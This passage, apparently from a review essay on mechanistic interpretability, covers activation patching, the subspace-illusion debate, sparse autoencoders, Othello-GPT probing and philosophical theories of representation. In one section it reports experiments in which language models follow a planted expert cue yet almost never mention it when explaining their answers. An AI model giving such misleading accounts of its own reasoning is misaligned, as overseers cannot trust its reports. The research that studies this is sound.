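- A part can affect a behaviour in more than one way, so the effect alone doesn't reveal the part's role.
- Even when the role of each part is known, it remains open how the parts depend on each other.
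- Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider their choice of parts in light of it.

In the XOR network, patching h2 shows that it lowers the output when both inputs are on. This fits at least two descriptions. h2 may be a switch that turns on when both inputs are on, or it may measure how far their sum exceeds 1. Using only 0 and 1 as inputs, we can't distinguish these descriptions. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, a switch would set h2 to 0 or 1, giving an output of 1.5 or −0.5. In fact, h2 is 0.5 and the output is 0.5, so the switch description is wrong.

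Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, in which researchers state the operation they think a part performs and use it to predict which later quantities should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. Part of the GPT-2 study meets this standard. Wang and colleagues separated the position signal from the name signal, which supported the claim that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a position, and not only that these heads matter.

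The last principle partly addresses the problem of non-uniqueness. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, while the heads that carried it out changed. An explanation can be right about the algorithm even if its list of heads holds for only one model. However, Hu and colleagues support their principles with examples from neuroscience and AI, and haven't shown that researchers who follow them reach better explanations.

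### Interventions through unused pathways

Replacing a whole head or layer is a crude intervention, because a large part may do several jobs at once. Subspace patching replaces only the component of the activations along a chosen direction and leaves the rest as it was:

patched = a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

Here, a is the list of activations on the current input, a′ is the list on the other input, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers often find v by training. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a program adjusts v until patching along it changes the output as an algorithm predicts.

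Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can produce the right output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and no ReLU:

p = x, q = 0, r = x

y = 0·p + 2·q + 1·r

The network copies its input to its output through r. The unit p changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and q would affect the output but is always 0. Run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5:

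| Patched along | (p, q, r) | y |
|---|---|---|
| p | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| q | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| r | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the diagonal between p and q | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal patch works as well as the patch along r. Because p differs between the two inputs, the patch moves the activations along the diagonal, which also changes q. No normal input changes q. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the network carries x along this diagonal.

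Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They chose the signal about the position of the repeated name, which the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, and trained directions to carry it. One direction was in the residual stream between the two groups of heads. The other was in an MLP between them, which has no significant role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions in its hidden layer can't affect anything later. The researchers also repeated the patch in the MLP with only the part of the learned direction that can have an effect through the MLP's outgoing weights, or "connected part" for short:

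| Replaced | Reduction in score difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but replacing one direction in it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that reduction disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. In the residual stream, replacing either the whole state or one direction had a large effect. After further experiments on how the model uses the learned direction in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction was genuine and the one in the MLP was at least partly an illusion. They gave a similar explanation for why researchers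 can change a fact in a model by editing weights that don't seem to store it.

### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, such cases are facts about how networks spread information over many units, and a good method should be able to find them.

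They also argued that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction of r is obviously correct, but it has a disconnected part, because a rise in r can cancel a fall in q on the way to the output. When they removed this part and repeated the patch from 5 into 1, they got 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction of r would count as an illusion under this test.

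This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and scaling this one gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patch then adds 1.6 to q and 0.8 to r, which brings the output back to 5. (Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the discrepancy larger.) But the diagonal direction also passes the scaled test, because its connected part points the same way. So neither version of the test can separate good from bad directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues called the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

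The objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The patch in the MLP switched only 4.2% of the answers, although the model normally gets 91.6% right. Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts often contribute to one signal, so a part that shifts the score difference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also switched about 4% of the answers through the MLP and about 70% through the residual stream. The two groups therefore largely agree on where the signal is, but disagree about whether a patch elsewhere that shifts the score difference by half is misleading, irrelevant or interesting.

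They came closer together afterwards. Atticus Geiger, one of the authors of the reply, joined the original researchers as a co-author of the final conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

The reply also complicates the account of the GPT-2 circuit. Wu and colleagues trained a direction separately in each head of the layer where the position signal mostly emerges, and none of these directions could switch the answer. Good results required many heads together, though leaving out either of the two S-inhibition heads in that layer hurt the results most, as expected from the circuit. Wang and colleagues seem to have identified the most important heads in a process that also involves others.

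### How much of the effect comes from the training

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied a more general puzzle. Patching one learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state at the same place. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state. If these scores measured what the network itself computes, one direction would contribute more than the whole state that contains it.

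They proved that, as long as a linear approximation holds, the effects of patching the orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In Makelov and colleagues' table, patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8% and patching the learned direction had an effect of 46.7%, so on this approximation the rest of the MLP would contribute about −55%. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favors such parts.

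To check that the training was responsible, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the goal of DAS, rewarding it for matching the effect of replacing the whole input instead of for ever larger effects. In the last state before the output, this removed most of the excess in fourteen models. Deeper inside the networks, DAS with its usual goal could change the output, mostly by altering attention, even where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

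Researchers can therefore check a result by patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no training, and reporting both effects. This shows how much of the effect the network produces without a trained intervention, though Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether the extra effect is an illusion. The check doesn't discredit all earlier work. When they repeated one published analysis, the path it traced through a language model held up, although the ranking of methods by size of effect did not mean what it seemed to. Their approximation is less accurate inside a network than near its output.

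### What sparse autoencoders find

Sparse autoencoders are also trained, so their features may reflect the autoencoder as much as the model under study. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a version of the randomisation test for heat maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on untrained copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the trained and random models got similar scores for how well automatic descriptions fitted them, and the autoencoders reconstructed both models' activations about equally accurately.

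A model with random weights still receives real text, so some of the structure in its activations may come from the text. The result shows that a feature can be easy to describe even if the model hasn't learned to compute anything with it, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those for random models.

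In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check the results against the right answer. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter, but a method meant to discover unknown features should do well on known ones.

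Dictionaries also vary. Researchers who ask for a larger dictionary often find that one feature splits into several narrower ones, and Hu and colleagues report that individual features can change from one training run to the next. The hidden layer of the XOR network shows why activations alone don't settle the matter. Its three possible lists are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and at least two dictionaries can rebuild them exactly:

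| Inputs on | With directions (1, 0) and (2, 1) | With directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | neither | neither |
| one | first | first |
| both | second | first and second |

In one dictionary, the direction (1, 0) is active when exactly one input is on, and in the other, when at least one is on. A preference for using few directions at a time favours the first dictionary, but that preference comes from the researcher. Williams and colleagues reply that feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes there is a single correct dictionary. Their reply works for splitting, where the narrower features may just be more detailed, but it doesn't explain features that appear in one run and vanish in the next with the same settings.

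### Sparse autoencoders in practical tests

A dictionary could be useful even if it isn't unique. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this by using sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the detectors' training data. These detectors did worse than simple linear probes trained directly on the model's activations. In March 2025 the team announced that, partly because of these results, it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

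*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. The researchers wrote in the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early successes repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare with, and that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the other methods. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

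These tests measured how well features work as input to a classifier. A classifier needs only information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but a mechanistic explanation needs parts that play a role in the computation. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore allow that sparse autoencoders may help with other tasks. Still, anyone who claims that the features are the model's building blocks has to explain why classifiers that use them do worse than a method that doesn't.

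Evidence that the traced mechanism is the right one is limited so far. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Researchers may therefore be able to trust a group of features more than any one of them. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku also offer support, since suppressing features changed the model's sums roughly as expected from the graph. A high average readability score can't replace this kind of evidence about particular features in a trained model.

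### The objection from scale

Better tools might solve some of these problems, but Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the project can succeed at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that influence one another weakly. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules.

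Hendrycks and Hiscott base part of their argument on the size of models. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been enough. An explanation short enough for a person to take in has to leave something out, and they think it will tend to leave out rare cases, which no simple rule covers and where many safety risks arise.

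Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns on more than a decade of interpretability research as roughly nonexistent. They cite a DeepMind team that spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The team found a group of parts that seemed responsible, but those parts explained the model's performance less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

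The record is less one-sided than they suggest. Three of the five lines of work they list are heuristic explanations: feature visualisation, heat maps, and a search for the sentences that most activate a unit in the language model BERT. The failures of these methods don't count against tracing a computation. The argument about size applies to explanations of a whole model, and a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names doesn't have to compress everything else it can do. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because the GPT-2 circuit was based on sentences from 15 templates and each attribution graph covers one text.

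Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic explanation has to start from the smallest parts. Mechanisms exist at many levels, and an account of how large groups of units interact is as mechanistic as an account of single units. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many units. On Williams and colleagues' view, a finding about such patterns could be part of a mechanistic explanation if researchers also work out what the patterns do and how they depend on each other.

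The two sides are closer on principle than the titles of their articles suggest. But the philosophical reply shows only that a higher-level mechanism would count, not that large models have mechanisms people can find and understand with reasonable effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly dispute the second claim.

### Judging methods by their use

Some leading researchers in the field now share part of this doubt. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast in 2025, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Nanda no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

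*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and judges methods by their results on that task. It tries simple approaches first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new methods only when these fail. This order makes sense given the experience with sparse autoencoders, whose early successes proved misleading when compared with strong simple methods.

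One reader objected to the change in a comment on the team's post, arguing that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work in this way. Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers have to choose between understanding the machine and improving a number. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* is more sympathetic, but warns that the more people optimise a stand-in task, the less it may have to do with the original problem, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

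A practical standard avoids some disputes about uniqueness, because two incompatible explanations can be equally useful. For the same reason, it can't show which of them is right. For example, a probe may detect harmful prompts very accurately from information that the model never uses. The probe would be a good detector, but it wouldn't explain what makes the model refuse a harmful request.

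## What it takes for a network to represent something

A probe that detects harmful prompts shows that a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Whether the model represents harmfulness depends on what "represent" means. Many machine learning researchers call any list of hidden activations a "representation", so in that field the claim may mean very little. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an internal state whose function is to carry information about something and so guide behaviour.

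Many explanations depend on the narrower sense. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher has to know what it would take for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly.

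### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle, which is the thing that does the representing, and a content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a road map, a printed line is the vehicle and the road is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a unit's activation or a direction across many units, and the content might be a curve or a dog's head.

Method papers often use "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in the world that the network recognizes. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's blog post, collects examples from Olah and colleagues' 2020 work on circuits. When they write that "features are connected by weights", the features must be inside the network, because that is where the weights are. But they also describe units "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features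 belong to the dog.

Finding a vehicle and finding its content are different tasks. A sparse autoencoder yields directions that may be vehicles, and the labels people give them are guesses about content. Williams and colleagues add that talk of "features" hides differences between kinds of content. A state might represent a property, such as being a capital city, or a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They also ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, which is the question a theory of content answers.

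### What h2 represents

Everything about the behaviour of h2 in the small XOR network is known, since its activation is always ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). That formula doesn't reveal whether h2 represents "both inputs are on" or "the sum exceeds one". The two descriptions agree on all four allowed inputs. They disagree on (2, 0), an input the network was not built for:

| Input | Inputs on | Sum | h1 | h2 | y |
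|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden activations are the same in both rows, so the rest of the network computes the same output for both. If 2 counts as "on", the right answer for (2, 0) is 1, because exactly one input is on. The network outputs 0. If h2 represents "both inputs are on", it misrepresents (2, 0), which helps explain the wrong answer. If h2 represents "the sum exceeds one", it is correct, and the network fails because the sum does not reliably indicate how many inputs are on.

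One family of theories ties content to information, or to causal covariation: a state represents what it reliably occurs with. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the four allowed inputs are equally likely, the uncertainty about whether both are on is

−¼·log₂(¼) − ¾·log₂(¾) ≈ 0.81 bits

Knowing h2 removes all of that uncertainty, but it also removes all uncertainty about whether the sum exceeds one, and knowing h1 does the same for both. Information alone therefore doesn't determine what is represented or which part of the network represents it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that such relations are everywhere in the physical world and can exist without a system that represents anything.

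The standard difficulty is accounting for error, because a representation can be false but information in this sense is always true, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains. A rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, but nobody would call the rock wrong. Since h2 is active for both (1, 1) and (2, 0), a covariation theory seems to give it the content "both inputs are on, or one of them is 2", which is true in both cases.

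The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a representation can be wrong by appealing to a learning period. On his account, a state's content is fixed by what it carries information about during learning, so later uses can be mistaken. If the small network had met only the four allowed inputs in training, h2's response to (2, 0) could count as a mistake. But h2 would have responded to (2, 0) during training too, if anyone had tried it, and it isn't clear why its content should depend on whether anyone did. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* also identifies the learning period as the problematic step in Dretske's account.

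Other theories appeal to function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because natural selection preserved them for pumping. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that many explanations in cognitive science rely on internal states that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlation, and that help a system perform a task stabilised by natural selection or learning.

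If training had produced the small network's weights, it would have kept h2 because h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are on, so h2 would represent "both inputs are on" and misrepresent (2, 0) as such a case. A theorist makes a similar judgement in saying that a brain area misrepresents a face-like object as a face. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that the theorist is assuming that faces matter more to the animal than face-like objects do.

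Theories of function often can't settle what a state represents, because its history of success fits more than one content. In training, the sum exceeded one exactly when both inputs were on, so detecting either condition would have helped equally. Proponents of these theories also disagree about what counts as an error. Harding notes that some of them deny that a state misrepresents when it works normally and only the environment is unusual, as with the input (2, 0). For language models, these theories must also specify which training is relevant, because the models usually go through several stages with different goals.

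Theories of structural resemblance start from maps. A map represents a city because distances on paper mirror distances between places. On the allowed inputs, the values of h1 (0, 1 and 2) mirror the number of inputs that are on, but h2 has only two values, too few to mirror anything in particular. Over a wider range, h2 rises in step with the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, so resemblance favours the reading on which h2 represents the sum, and on that reading h2 is right about (2, 0). But resemblances are easy to find, and the two values of h2 could equally mirror a cold day and a warm one. Defenders therefore usually require that the system use the resemblance, so they also have to say what the system is doing.

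Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, has a more deflationary view. She holds that the core of an explanation is the mathematical function a system computes, and that talk of everyday content is a gloss the theorist adds to connect the computation with the task. Someone explaining how the network computes XOR may gloss h2 as "both inputs are on", while someone studying its response to stronger inputs may prefer "the sum exceeds one". h2 is wrong about the input (2, 0) only under the first gloss.

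This view avoids the search for a hidden fact that would settle what a network represents, but it makes it hard to see what content explains. If researchers assign content for their own purposes, they can't discover that a network represents one thing rather than another, and a misrepresentation doesn't seem able to cause a wrong answer. A defender can reply that the computation still rules out most glosses. For example, "exactly one input is on" would be a bad gloss for h2 whatever the researchers' purposes.

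### Three criteria that researchers can test

Harding doesn't choose between full theories of content. She takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment. In her framework, a network's activations represent a property if:

- they carry information about it (information);
- the network uses that information to perform a task (use);
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent it (misrepresentation).

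She presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

To test whether a network contains information about a property, researchers train a probe and check whether it can predict the property on new inputs. A probe that answers "both on" whenever h2 is above 0.5 is right on all four allowed inputs.

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers make that property harder to read from the activations while keeping other properties as readable as before. If the network uses the property, its output should get worse in a way that reflects the lost information. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and researchers obscure the information in its activations about whether the subject is singular. The model should then become unsure whether to continue with "is" or "are". If it switched from "is" to "was" instead, its performance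 might also get worse, but that would be no evidence that it used the difference between singular and plural.

For h2, the blurred value is 0.5, halfway between its two usual values. Holding it there gives outputs of −1, 0 and 1 when zero, one and two inputs are on. All of these are wrong, so the network uses h2.

Nobody knows exactly how later layers in a large network read a property, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention should make every successful probe less certain, provided the probe reads the activations in a way later layers plausibly could. Researchers can't check every such probe, but they can train and check several.

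To test for misrepresentation, researchers look at inputs on which the network fails. They change the activations so that probes read the correct property, and see whether the output improves. In the BERT example, they would change the activations so that a probe classifies "waltzes" as a noun instead of a verb. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, this would support the claim that it had misrepresented the word.

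For the small network at (2, 0), correcting "both inputs are on" means changing h2 from 1 to 0, which raises the output from 0 to 2. The new answer is right if any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, but it is still just as far from 1 as before. The remaining error comes from h1, which is 2 although only one input is on. Changing h1 to 1 as well makes the output 1.

This test can't decide between the two contents, because researchers need to choose a property before they can correct h2. If they choose "the sum exceeds one", h2 is already right. Harding acknowledges that her criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate. She suggests that if researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. This is the situation with h2 on the four allowed inputs.

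*Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes similar conditions for information and use but raises two objections to Harding's framework. The first is that her tests show only that a system represents a property for a particular task, which makes the claim less general and less useful in explanations. The second is that misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. The case of (2, 0) partly supports the second objection, since correcting h2 alone doesn't fully repair the output. But without the possibility of error, it's hard to say what distinguishes a representation from a state that merely carries information and has effects.

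### Removing one property at a time

It is hard to remove one property from a network's activations without disturbing others. In a well-known method called iterative null space projection, researchers train a linear probe to read the property, then remove the part of the activations that the probe relies on. They repeat this with a new probe on what remains until linear probes no longer succeed. If the model then does worse at its task, this suggests that it was using the property.

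Harding objects that this method may leave information behind, because a non-linear probe can still succeed where every linear one fails. It can also remove too much, because different properties may share directions in the activations, so erasing one can damage another. A drop in performance then doesn't show which property the model was using.

Both hidden units of the small network carry information about whether both inputs are on. Suppose the first probe reads this from h2. The method sets h2 to 0, but a second probe can still read the property from h1, which is above 1.5 only when both inputs are on. The method then sets h1 to 0. The output is now 0 for every input, so the network gets (1, 0) wrong. Setting h1 to 0 also erased whether any input is on, so this error doesn't show that the network used "both inputs are on", though a researcher might conclude that it did.

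Harding still thinks the method can give coarse evidence, and that researchers can build on it to design more precise interventions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes one such intervention, which tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers falsified the information instead of erasing it, changing the activations as little as possible so that they encoded, for example, that a word outside a relative clause was inside it.

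Harding worries that the activation copied from another input during activation patching may also misrepresent the property. If it does, patching won't test whether a correct representation would have improved the output.

### Information that a network doesn't use

According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a strong form of the assumption behind probing is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can reliably predict it. One influential argument, based on comparing probes across the layers of BERT, is that the model handles surface features first, then syntax, then meaning, in the same order as older language software. But a probe would work as well on h3, the unused copy of h2, as on h2 itself.

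*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows the same gap in a larger network. The researchers trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and also probed an untrained copy with random weights. The untrained copy's first choice was illegal 93% of the time, so it had not learned to use the position on the board. Yet probes could tell whether a tile was black, white or empty with an error rate of 25% to 29%, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". The random weights had preserved some information about the moves, and the probes had learned to decode it.

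### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Predicting legal moves therefore seems to require keeping track of the board.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, such as "A4", without giving it a board or the rules. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, they trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

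They then trained probes to read the state of each tile. In the network trained on random games, the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, lowered it to 1.7%. On the untrained copy, non-linear probes did hardly better than linear ones, so their extra power alone doesn't explain the result.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one tile changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the change in later layers, which would otherwise have restored information about the original board. If the changed board had ten legal moves, they compared these with the network's ten most probable predictions and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted.

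Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can produce. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59, so the network can't have been recalling similar boards from its training. The low error counts also partly address Harding's concern about side effects, because the network would have made more mistakes elsewhere on the board if the intervention had badly damaged the information about other tiles.

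Li and colleagues also used these interventions to make a new kind of heat map, which shows how much altering each tile changes the probability of a predicted move. For the network trained on random games, the high-scoring tiles were exactly those that made the move legal. The network's input was a list of moves, but the map showed the board that the researchers had found with their probes.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) interprets the same network differently. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75% accuracy, but those for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. A disc is "mine" if it is the current player's colour, so the same disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with each turn.

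The small XOR network helps explain why linear probes for colour did so badly. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. Working out its colour from whose disc it is and which colour I am playing requires the same kind of combination as XOR, which no weighted sum can compute. A non-linear probe can do this calculation itself, so its success didn't show that the network had done it.

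With the new probes, Nanda and colleagues could change a tile by adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way led to an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than with the earlier method, and removing a disc led to an average of 0.02.

Both sets of interventions worked, although the researchers described what the network represents in different ways. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes whose disc it is, so the interventions can't show whether the network represents colour or ownership. The linear probes favour ownership, as does the finding that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

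Nanda and colleagues warn that a property that seems natural to people may not be natural for a network. They imagine a network that computes the force of gravity and has a unit whose activation is the square of a distance. This unit could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They suggest that the choice between these descriptions may depend on the observer.

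Othello-GPT's representation of the board only partly explains how it predicts moves. From about move 30, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have a simpler method for late positions, where few tiles are empty and most of them may be legal moves. But the network still used the board to some extent in these positions. When the researchers altered its representation of the board, its predictions averaged 0.112 errors relative to the new board, compared with 1.988 without the intervention. They conclude that the network may use several circuits for the same task.

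In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without labelled examples, and find that the models learned similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. Their results make it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to one network. Accuracy and similarity are evidence that the models' internal states contain information about the board, but interventions are needed to provide evidence that the models use it.

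It is also unclear whether the network represents the board or only the list of moves. The list determines the position, so every fact about the board is also a fact about the list, which is all the network has ever received. Structural resemblance offers some support for the board. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights with one point for each tile, the points roughly followed the board's grid, but the probes for the untrained network also produced a somewhat jumbled version of the grid. Harding avoids this problem by choosing the task in advance and asking only which properties of the input a network represents.

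### Controls for claims of use

Interventions on larger language models usually have a less specific outcome than the legal moves on one particular board. An output may change because the intervention altered the intended property, or only because it disturbed the network. Harding describes a common safeguard from a study by Elazar and colleagues, who compared the effect of removing a property from the activations with that of removing the same number of random dimensions.

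A random direction may be too weak a comparison. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that the control should come from the same procedure as the intervention and lack only the identity of the property under test. Researchers would then count only the difference between the two effects as evidence of use:

effect specific to the property = effect of the intervention − effect of its control

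The experiments tested whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. But when asked for an explanation, three of the four models tested mentioned the cue as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases. The models might have used information about the cue without mentioning it, or made up a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

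Eftekharizadeh examined three kinds of evidence that the explanation used the cue, each with its own control:

| Evidence | Other possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts account for most of the effect | They matter for producing any text | Parts of the same kind and general importance |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would do so | Activations from a run with a different cue or with neutral text |
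| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The information is there but unused | A direction found in the same way from scrambled labels |

In the three main models, no kind of evidence passed its control, though each looked favourable at first. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction, which is the usual control. That comparison alone would have supported the claim that the model used the cue. But a direction found from scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue had named.

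A fourth model passed the control on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, which might explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, and recommends that researchers always measure how much they change the activations, because setting two directions to the same length doesn't guarantee equal changes.

These results cover only a few models and one kind of cue, and a failed control doesn't show that a model never uses the information. The model might use it through a part that nobody tested, or in a non-linear form that the direction doesn't capture. Eftekharizadeh therefore takes a failure to mean only that the experiment has not established use. The Othello interventions have an advantage, because a change that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to produce the legal moves for one particular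 altered board.

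## Why method papers limit their claims about meaning

An experiment can show that a model uses a piece of information without showing how to describe the state that carries it. Researchers who publish a new method therefore have to decide how much to say about meaning. Some don't mention it, while others claim in a title that a model knows something.

### What researchers claim for their methods

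Researchers can usually make heat maps and synthetic images without interpreting the inside of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients and Simonyan and colleagues' synthetic images of whole classes both explain only the network's output, so neither depends on what any hidden unit means.

People who study a network's internal parts need a word for what they are looking for, and the usual word is "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions:

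- A feature is any function of the input. This seems too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features but "cat plus car" looks like a mixture.
- A feature is a property of the input that people can understand. This seems too narrow, because AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover an important chemical structure that nobody understands yet.
- A feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to representing.

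Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with the last definition in mind, though they called it slightly circular. It relies on the word "representing" without explaining it, and nobody can say how large a network is large enough. It also leaves out quantities a network may need that aren't properties of the input, such as a count of how often the network has repeated a step. They said they weren't very attached to this definition and thought it "probably important to not prematurely attach to a definition". A footnote cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose book *Proofs and Refutations* is about how definitions change during research.

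Their experiments didn't need a general definition, because they made the data themselves and each number in the input was a feature by decree. The network squeezes the input x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the smallest case, there are two features and a single hidden number. Let the weights W be 1 and −1 and the biases b be 0, so that h = x1 − x2 and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

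| Features on | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | (1, 0) |
| second | −1 | (0, 1) |
| both | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network rebuilds either feature perfectly but loses both when they occur together. This is superposition, and it works well if features are rarely on at the same time. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model and calls each column of W the "representation vector" of one feature. Researchers can then use the geometry of these vectors to determine exactly which features the network represents, but only because they fixed the list of features before training. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

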